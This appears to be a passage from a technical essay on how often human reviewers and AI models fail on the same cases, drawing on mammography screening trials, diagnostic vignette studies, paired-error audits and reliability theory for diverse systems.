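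Two older studies give enough detail for a comparison. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers Danish women screened between 2014 and 2018. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a model that scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the table counts a score of 10 as a flag. The human channel is again the programme's final decision:

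| | Britain | Britain, without the next screening | Denmark | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers | 2,001 | 1,212 | 2,033 | 1,254 |
| Programme missed | 56% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| Model missed | 46% | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Both missed | 42% | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Share of the programme's misses that the model also missed | 75% | 75% | 77% | 60% |
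| Model's false alarm rate | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 9% |

The ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.0, partly because follow-up differed. The share of the programme's misses that each model also missed varies less, and is lowest for the model that raised the most false alarms.

A study of interval cancers alone found the same pattern. Muzna Nanaa, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran a commercial model on the earlier screening mammograms of 514 women with interval cancers. Two readers had examined each mammogram without detecting the cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers*, the model flagged 23.5% of the cancers at a threshold that gave false alarms for 4% of healthy women, and 35.2% at one that gave false alarms for 11%. It therefore missed 76.5% and 64.8% of them, respectively. Calculating a ratio would also require the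 model's miss rate on cancers that readers caught, and the study included none of those.

Some of the model's flags marked the wrong place. At the stricter threshold, the model marked the correct place in 76.9% of the interval cancers it flagged, or 18% of all 514. In the two British services that Warren and colleagues studied, the model flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the correct place in only 16%. Counting a flag in the wrong place as a success makes joint misses look rarer than they are.

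*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that the screening programme had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. These results agree with the prediction that the covariance is positive, and they are an example of a model improving mainly on cases that people already get right.

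If the mix of cancers was the same as in the earlier Norwegian study, the upgrade lowered the model's own miss rate from 23% to 18%. The joint miss rate stayed at about 13%, and the ratio rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The same thing happened in the earlier worked example when a developer improved the model only on ordinary cases. The upgraded model caught no more of the cancers that radiologists miss, although a hospital that judged it by overall accuracy would expect it to.

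### Which cancers are hard for both

Researchers can also start with the model's misses and ask how many of them people caught. Sung Eun Song of Korea University Anam Hospital and colleagues did this in a *Radiology* study of 1,097 invasive breast cancers diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports that a commercial model missed 14% of the cancers and that radiologists had also missed about a third of those, or roughly 5% of the total.

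The article gives no overall miss rate for the radiologists, so the ratio is unknown. If the radiologists missed fewer than a third of all the cancers, joint misses were more common than they would be if the misses were independent.

The model was more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade, in dense breast tissue or outside the areas where tumours usually appear. Radiologists judged that 62% of the cancers it missed were visible enough to act on. A radiologist who knows these patterns can look harder for such cancers, but small tumours and dense tissue are difficult for radiologists too.

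Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, measured this shared difficulty more directly. They took 729 cancers detected by the Australian screening programme, in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had read as normal. Experienced radiologists then compared the two mammograms. They concluded that 188 of the cancers had been visible the first time and that the original readers should have acted on them. Two models, adapted to Australian images, gave these results:

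| | Missed by the first model | Missed by the second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers that both original readers had overlooked | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| All other cancers | 10.5% | 12.8% |

Both models missed the overlooked cancers about 1.6 times as often as the others. They also did worse when two radiologists who knew that cancer was present disagreed about its exact location. The first model's miss rate rose from 4.5% when the radiologists agreed almost perfectly to 9.2% when they agreed poorly. This disagreement is a rough measure of how hard a cancer is for people to detect, and it doesn't depend on anyone missing the cancer.

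Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model could find more than 80% of the cancers that two readers overlook, which seems to conflict with the 24% to 35% in the Cambridge study. Their figure is probably higher because the models read the later mammograms, on which the programme had already detected the cancers. The models caught nearly nine in ten of the cancers that radiologists couldn't see on the earlier mammograms, even when the radiologists knew the diagnosis. The results are therefore good evidence that the same cancers tend to be hard for people and models, but they don't reliably show how many a model would have caught the first time. The 729 cancers also included no known interval cancers, so they leave out many of the cases that readers and models are both most likely to miss.

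### From a flag to a recall

*AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, by Allegretto, reports a study of 42,236 Dutch mammograms by Ritse Mann of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues, including van Winkel. The study compared one reader plus a model with the usual two readers. Follow-up identified 580 mammograms from women with cancer, including cancers that surfaced later. Two readers had recalled 291 of these women. One reader or the model flagged 349, though a flag helps only if someone acts on it. Both missed the other 231, or 40%, which is close to the 41% in the larger British study, even though the two studies used different companies' models. The article doesn't give separate miss rates for the reader and the model, so there is no ratio to compare.

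Recalling everyone that either the reader or the model flagged would have meant 2,112 recalls instead of 1,244, so Mann and colleagues called for an effective way to arbitrate disagreements.

Warren and colleagues tested how much of the benefit survives arbitration. They asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to decide 8,732 cases by each service's usual rules. For cases involving the model, the pairs saw its marks alongside the first reader's opinion. These are the miss rates for the 723 cancers:

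| | Both channels missed | Missed after arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two human readers | 44.3% | 52.0% |
| One human reader and the model | 34.6% | 50.8% |

Replacing the second reader with the model lowered the joint miss rate by nearly 10 percentage points, but the final miss rate by only about 1 point. The arbitrators overruled the model on 93 cancers it had flagged, 80 of which had been found only after the original screening.

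Some of these decisions were reasonable given the evidence. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the model had marked only the wrong places. The arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the model doesn't use, and may have dismissed some flags because the breast hadn't changed. More than nine in ten of the cases they decided came from healthy women. In these two services, arbitration errors cancelled most of the gain from pairing a reader with a different kind of channel.

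### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real use comes from Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with a model's support. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* give these figures:

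| | Two radiologists | With the model's support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of recorded cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the rate was not appreciably worse with the model.

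MASAI is strong evidence about the whole system, but it can't isolate the covariance between radiologists and the model. If a cancer got a low risk score, only one radiologist read the mammogram, and the score may have reassured them. The model also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. The radiologists' chance of failing therefore depended on the model's output, as in the sequential model.

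The supported group's miss rate of 19.5% is consistent with very different kinds of dependence. It would arise if the model missed 20% of cancers and the radiologists missed 10% of those it caught and 57.5% of those it missed. It would also arise if the model missed 10% and the radiologists' rates were 15% and 60%. Even if researchers knew which was true, they couldn't tell how much of the gap between the radiologists' two rates came from the model's influence and how much from shared difficulty.

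Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to run the same model on the control group's mammograms. The radiologists who read those mammograms never saw the model's output, so the comparison could show how often it would have missed the same cancers they did.

The trial also gives a rough idea of how many misses go unrecorded. Screening and interval cancers together come to 6.8 per 1,000 women in the control group and 8.0 in the supported group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same rate of cancer, so the difference suggests that radiologists missed more than one cancer per 1,000 women in the control group that the record doesn't include. Counting those cancers as misses would lower the control group's detection rate from 73.8% to about 63%. Some of them may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening will find, and the supported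 group probably has unrecorded misses too.

### Written medical cases

Written cases avoid the problem of hidden misses because their correct answers are already known. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 such cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses. Five language models received the same information, and each listed its top five diagnoses. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which far stronger models have since replaced.

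A miss here means that the correct diagnosis appears nowhere on the list. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models missed it in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. Zöller and colleagues also combined the answers of five physicians at a time, and these groups missed it in 22% of cases. The published percentages give approximate joint miss rates:

| | With the best model | With the worst model |
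| --- | --- | --- |
| One physician and the model both miss | 24% | 34% |
| Independence predicts | 17% | 26% |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Five physicians and the model both miss | 15% | 19% |
| Independence predicts | 7% | 12% |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ratio is higher for the better model and for the more reliable human channel, as expected from the theory. Combining five physicians' judgments removes many mistakes that only one of them would make, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are on cases that are hard for most physicians. Many of those cases are also hard for the models.

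Zöller and colleagues nevertheless stress that people and models make different errors. When a physician and a model both failed, they were less likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than two models were. This is consistent with a ratio above 1, because the study measured whether two judges gave the same wrong diagnosis, not whether both were wrong.

Different wrong answers would be no better than identical ones in a reactor protection system, since both mean that the system has failed. In diagnosis, they help in two ways. Two different wrong answers at least show that the case needs checking, whereas two identical ones look like confirmation. And when many judges vote, their wrong answers are spread over thousands of possible diseases, while their correct answers add up. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either alone.

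The joint miss rates may not apply to ordinary patients. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and may have left out both very simple and very difficult ones. The models always listed five diagnoses, but a physician could stop at one, which would raise the physicians' miss rate even on cases that weren't especially hard for them. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of how often unaided clinicians and a language model both fail on the same cases from a hospital that planned to use the model.

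## Measuring shared failure and claiming reliability from it

Researchers still multiply separate failure rates to predict how often a person and an AI system will fail together. Radpour (2026) does this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a response to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70%. Radpour replies that an AI can be a useful second check even if it misses many hazards. In one example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%. Radpour multiplies these rates to get a joint miss rate of 8%, and counts this as a gain of 12 percentage points over the person alone.

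The two separate rates don't determine the joint rate. If the AI caught every hazard the person missed, the joint rate would be 0%. If it missed all of those hazards, the joint rate would be 20% and the AI would add nothing. In general, if PH and PM are the separate failure rates,

max(0, PH + PM − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(PH, PM).

Radpour's argument that a mediocre AI could help is sound, but the gain could be anything from 0 to 20 points. For a tired night-shift worker who misses 50% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%, Radpour gives a joint miss rate of 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

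Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on the person's and the AI's errors being weakly correlated, and expects this because an AI doesn't get tired or grow used to familiar risks. A person's errors from fatigue may well be unrelated to the AI's. But some hazards, such as a build-up of static electricity, are hard for even an alert person to notice. Radpour has no counts of hazards that a person and an AI both missed. The full gain also requires the person to act on every correct warning, which Radpour accepts may not happen.

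For reliable channels, the product can be wrong by a much larger factor. If a person and a model each fail once in 1,000 cases, multiplying gives one joint failure in a million, but the true rate could be 1,000 times as high.

### The paired-error audit

The most direct way to narrow the range is to have the person and the model judge the same cases separately, then count the joint failures. Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital do this before adopting a language model. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's output, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. Evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case then has one of four outcomes, which occur at these rates in a made-up audit of 1,000 cases:

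| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. The observed rate is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. With only 15 joint errors, the 95% interval for the joint rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%.

Amoei and colleagues want the hospital to set a limit on the joint error rate before the audit, and suggest rejecting a model if its rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. In the example, the limit is 0.855%. The whole interval lies above it, so the model fails. If the interval included the limit, the audit would be too small to decide, and the hospital would have to check more cases or restrict the model's use.

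Passing an audit is much harder than failing one. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with these error rates and independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Such a pair would average about seven joint errors in 1,000 cases, but it passes only with two or fewer, because only then is the top of the interval below the limit. By the same method, the pair would need an audit of about 41,000 cases to have a 90% chance of passing.

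Few real pairs are likely to be independent. The ratios calculated from screening records and written medical cases ranged from 1.3 to 3.0, so a large enough audit would reject all of those pairs. Some of the rejected models could still be useful. In the worked example, the model is right in 84% of the cases the clinician gets wrong.

A limit on the ratio can also favour the worse model. Suppose a second model is wrong in 30% of cases, independently of the clinician. Its ratio is 1, but both are wrong in 2.85% of cases, nearly twice as many as with the first model. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, which should exclude this one. But a model that improves mainly on cases clinicians usually get right can have a higher ratio and a slightly lower joint error rate than before, and a limit on the ratio would penalise the improvement. A limit on the joint error rate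 avoids this problem. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases in which an error could cause serious harm.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit's precision depends mainly on how many joint failures it finds. Ten joint failures give a margin of error of roughly 60% of the estimated rate, and 100 give a margin of about 20%. Finding 100 takes about 10,000 cases if the joint failure rate is 1%, and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%. An audit that finds no joint failures in n cases supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

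For misses, only cases with something to miss count towards these totals. In a screening programme where seven women in 1,000 have cancer, collecting 1,000 cancer cases would require mammograms from about 143,000 women.

A hospital can save clinicians' time if it already knows the correct answers and the model is deterministic, because joint errors can occur only in the cases the model gets wrong. At the rates in the worked example, finding 100 joint errors would take about 6,700 cases. The hospital could run the model on all of them, then ask clinicians to judge only the 500 or so the model got wrong, mixed with 1,000 chosen at random to measure the clinicians' overall error rate. This takes about 1,500 judgements instead of 6,700, though seeing so many difficult cases might change how the clinicians behave.

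In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) examined whether failures of only one program could also help an assessor estimate the rate at which two programs fail together. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate and updates it with test results. In one example, the assessor knows that the two programs fail 10 and 5 times per 10,000 cases, and initially considers every joint failure rate from 0 to 5 per 10,000 equally likely. In a test of 10,000 cases, the first program then fails 10 times and the second 5 times, but never on the same case. An assessor who recorded only whether the whole system worked would be 95% sure that the joint rate was below 2.9 per 10,000. One who recorded both programs' results would be 95% sure that it was below 1.8 per 10,000.

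Using each program's results as well as the system's can also raise the estimated rate of joint failure. If all five of the second program's failures were joint failures, the assessor's middle estimate would be 4.4 per 10,000 using both programs' results, compared with 3.75 using only the system's.

These gains are modest and depend on the starting distribution. With one standard choice, used because it simplifies the calculations, the separate results make no difference. In the example above, a test in which neither program fails would make the assessor less confident in the pair. Because the separate failure rates are fixed, more overlap between the programs' failures means fewer cases in which either fails, so a test with no failures is evidence of overlap.

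### Planting flaws that the model did not make

The audit requires two separate judgements, which aren't available when a person reviews something the model has made, such as code. For this situation, Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio using two functions: b(x), the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x), the probability that the reviewer misses the flaw if there is one. When a model builds and a person reviews, these functions are m(x) and w(x) in the sequential model of Strigini and colleagues. The coherence index is a different quantity from Ghanem's t(x), although it has the same symbol.

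A flaw gets through on task x with probability m(x) × w(x), so the ratio is

E[m × w] / (E[m] × E[w]).

E[w] is hard to estimate because it is an average over all tasks, including those in which the model made no mistake. The reviewer's miss rate on the model's own flaws can't take its place. The rate at which flaws get through is the model's flaw rate times that miss rate, so the ratio would always come out as 1. Ghanem's solution is to plant flaws that come from somewhere other than the model and measure how many the reviewer misses. The ratio then becomes

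(miss rate on the model's own flaws) / (miss rate on the planted flaws).

Suppose a model makes 2,000 code changes and introduces a flaw in 100 of them. The reviewer misses 40 of these flaws, so flaws get through in 2% of changes. The reviewer also misses 20 of 100 planted flaws. If the reviewer's misses were independent of the model's mistakes, flaws would get through in 1% of changes (5% × 20%), so the ratio of the observed rate to the rate expected under independence is 2.

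The ratio depends heavily on which flaws are planted. It would be 4 if they were more obvious and the reviewer missed only 10, and 1 if they were subtler and the reviewer missed 40. The planted flaws should therefore be of the same kinds as the model's and appear in a similar range of tasks. The share of changes with a flaw that gets through, which matters most for safety, would be 2% whichever flaws were planted.

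Ghanem recommends a separate ratio, with a confidence interval, for each kind of flaw. A reviewer might miss memory errors independently of the model but tend to miss the same access-control flaws. The test set should also include code without flaws, and its owners should keep it secret and replace it regularly so that nobody can tune a system to pass it.

Ghanem has not yet made such a measurement, but argues that the usual evidence of independence cannot replace it. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines a reviewer's independence from the developer in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies could meet all three conditions while using the same AI model.

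### Failure rates for classes of cases

An assessor without joint counts may still know how often each channel fails on each class of case. Suppose half the hazards in Radpour's example are chemical and half are electrical. The person misses 5% of the chemical hazards and 35% of the electrical ones, while the AI misses 20% and 60%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 40%. If they miss hazards independently within each class, both miss 1% of the chemical hazards and 21% of the electrical ones, or 11% of all hazards instead of the 8% given by multiplying their overall rates.

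Littlewood and colleagues write the joint failure rate as

P(both fail) = PH × PM + cov₁ + cov₂,

where cov₁ is the covariance between the two channels' class failure rates and cov₂ is the average covariance within classes. Class rates give cov₁, which is 3 percentage points here, but reveal nothing about cov₂. Littlewood and colleagues expect cov₂ to be positive for most pairs of programs, because the cases in a class tend to pose similar problems for both development teams. A regulator could then reject any claim that the joint rate is below 11%. This figure limits how good a claim can be, but the true rate may well be higher. For a person and a model, cov₂ could also be negative, so the limit itself rests on an assumption.

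Coarse classes can hide much of the covariance. Suppose that half the electrical hazards are exposed wires and half are build-ups of static. The person misses 10% of the wires and 60% of the static hazards, and the AI misses 30% and 90%. The averages for electrical hazards are still 35% and 60%, but the estimated joint miss rate rises again:

| Classes with separate rates | Joint rate if independent within classes | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
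| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hazards together | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| Chemical, electrical | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| Chemical, wires, static | 14.75% | 12.5% | 20% |

The last two columns come from applying the earlier inequality to each class and adding up the results. The lowest possible joint miss rate rises in the last row because the person misses 60% of static hazards and the AI misses 90%, so at least half of the static hazards must be missed by both. The highest possible rate stays at 20% because the person does better than the AI in every class. If the AI instead missed 60% of chemical hazards and 20% of electrical ones, its overall miss rate would be the same, but the joint rate could be no higher than 12.5%.

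In *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) found that such upper limits depend greatly on how failure rates vary between classes and how finely the data record this variation. Before a system goes into use, an assessor can sometimes establish a limit very close to its true failure rate.

Class rates also help to predict what happens when the case profile changes. These are the results for three laboratories, assuming independence within the three classes:

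| Chemical / wires / static | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss | Coincident-failure ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 20% | 40% | 14.75% | 1.8 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 33.75% | 57.5% | 28% | 1.4 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 7.5% | 25% | 2% | 1.1 |

The second laboratory has a lower ratio than the first but nearly twice the joint miss rate, so a safety officer can't take either figure from one laboratory and apply it to another. The officer can reuse the class rates if the person and the AI handle each class as they did before.

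### Worst cases from partial knowledge

An assessor may have class rates for only one channel, for example when studies show how often people miss each kind of hazard but the AI's supplier gives only an overall rate. The worst-case calculation described earlier for a reactor protection system then gives a limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014) call this calculation "bin-filling" in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*. The assessor assigns the less well understood channel's failures to the class where the other channel is weakest, then to the next weakest, until all the failures are assigned.

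In the first laboratory, the AI misses 40% of hazards. Static hazards make up 25% of the total. In the worst case, the AI misses all of them, and its remaining misses, 15% of the total, are all exposed wires. The person misses 60% of the static hazards and 10% of the exposed wires, so the joint miss rate is at most 16.5% (25% × 60% + 15% × 10%).

The improvement can be much greater for reliable channels. In one example from the 2014 paper, an assessor who knows only the overall failure rates of the two channels can claim only that they fail together less than about 466 times in a million. Knowing the hardware's failure rate in each class lowers this limit to 7.3 in a million. Assuming that the software is equally likely to fail in every class gives 0.68 in a million, but the true rate could be nearly 11 times higher.

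Bishop and colleagues warned in 2004 that the bin-filling limit is too optimistic if, for the channel with known class rates, difficulty varies within a class. Equal difficulty may be a reasonable assumption for pumps and valves, where every case in a class needs the same equipment to work. The assumption is harder to defend for people, because one static hazard may be much easier to notice than another. If the AI missed exactly the hazards that the person missed, the joint rate could still be 20%.

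Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, calculate limits on the joint failure rate using only the hardest and easiest cases. For two programs with the same difficulty function, the average joint failure rate can't exceed the failure rate of one program times the highest value of θ(x). If no case makes more than 4% of programs fail, adding a second program prevents at least 96% of failures on average, whatever the case profile.

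The same reasoning works for a person and a model that judge separately. In the earlier worked example, the model fails on 4.8% of cases, and reviewers fail on at most 40% of any type of case. Both therefore fail together on at most 1.92% of cases (40% of 4.8%), even if nobody knows which cases the model gets wrong. But if there is one type of case that nobody gets right, such as a tumour that leaves no trace on a mammogram, the reviewers' highest failure rate becomes 100% and the limit rises to the model's own failure rate of 4.8%.

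Bishop and Strigini also give a limit that requires knowing only k, the number of times harder the hardest case is than the easiest. The coincident-failure ratio for two programs from the same population is at most (k + 1)² / 4k. The difficulty function measured for the displacement problem had a k of about 2.25, so the ratio could not exceed 1.17 for any mix of inputs. If k were 100, the limit would be 25.5, and if some cases never caused a failure, there would be no limit of this kind. Bishop and Strigini suggest estimating k from how complex the program's logic is for different cases, but say there is not yet a credible way to estimate difficulty for a particular safety system.

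### What an assessor may claim

The first laboratory shows how the strength of a claim depends on the evidence. Each row of the table gives the highest joint miss rate consistent with one kind of evidence, except the last row, which gives the upper limit of a 95% interval.

| Evidence | Joint miss rate is at most | What else has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rates for both | 20% | Both rates apply to this laboratory's mix of hazards |
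| Class rates for both | 20% | The assessor knows how common each class is |
| Class rates for the person, overall rate for the AI | 16.5% | All hazards in a class are equally hard for the person, who works without the AI's output |
| Class rates for both | 14.75% | The same as in the row above |
| 59 joint misses among 400 hazards | 18.6% | The 400 hazards are typical, and nothing has changed since the test |

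The lower figures in the third and fourth rows depend on assumptions about what happens within each class. The joint count doesn't require those assumptions, so 18.6% may be the safer claim even though it is higher than 14.75%. More cases would narrow the interval, but if they were grouped into the same broad classes, they would not show whether the assumptions were right.

None of these figures measures how often a person using the AI fails. If the person sees the AI's output before deciding, or can dismiss a correct warning, an assessor has to test the person and the AI together and count wrong final decisions. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first audit shows only how many errors the model could help to correct. They also recommend asking a second clinician who has seen neither answer when the first clinician and the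 model disagree.

### When a measurement expires

A joint failure rate describes a particular model, group of people, case profile and way of working. Updating the model can invalidate the rate, even if the update makes the model more accurate. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test records rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 records wrong that the original had got right. If the accuracy was exactly 99%, nearly half of the retrained network's errors were new.

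If another channel had been failing on those 784 records, the first version of the network would have compensated, but the retrained version would not. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility for a self-driving vehicle that measures distance with a camera and a laser scanner. They suggest that retraining the camera's network could improve it overall but make it worse in cases where the scanner fails, though they did not test this.

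Amoei and colleagues call a decline in how well the clinician and the model compensate for each other's errors "complementarity drift". It can occur when a new version of the model makes more of its errors on cases that clinicians find hard, or when clinicians start to defer to the model. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep counting the four outcomes on samples of real cases, and that a named person have the power to pause the model and a duty to order a new audit after any significant update. Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever the model, its supplier or its training changes. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the model with how often the model is wrong, since a reviewer who never overrides a model that makes errors isn't really reviewing it.

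Frequent model updates can make an audit's result out of date before the audit is finished. A hospital that can check 1,000 cases a month would need 20 months to audit 20,000 cases, while the supplier might update the model twice a year.

If people worked without the model, however, their judgements can be reused when it changes. The hospital can run the new version on the same cases and count the joint failures again. It should add new cases over time, because a developer who has seen the old ones could improve the model on those cases alone. New staff, different training or a change in the kinds of patients would still require new human judgements. So would any arrangement in which people see the model's output, because r(x) and w(x) may change with every version.

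### Testing the whole system instead

Models of coincident failure may seem unnecessary if an assessor has to test the whole arrangement anyway. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that the simplest way to assess a system is to observe how often it fails in real or simulated use. Such a test needs no difficulty functions and includes the effects of influence and adjudication.

Such a trial can be impossible when failures have to be very rare. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries, which would take existing fleets decades or even centuries. Testing on public roads also endangers other people before anyone has reasonable evidence that the vehicle is safe.

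Artificial tests are quicker, but they may not represent real use. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart indoors by placing a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart. The vision software often identified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the car. This problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, and it might not appear on a road either. Trials with people may also fail to represent real use if the cases are unusually difficult or the participants know they are being tested.

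The models still need data, which can take a lot of work to collect. Littlewood and colleagues concede that, for models of systems that move between different operating conditions, estimating the failure rates usually takes at least as much work as testing the system directly.

A trial can provide more than an overall failure rate if researchers record the class of each case, the AI's output and the person's decision. An analyst can then use the sequential model to forecast failure rates for a different mix of patients or a better AI, as in the earlier example with easy and difficult cancers.
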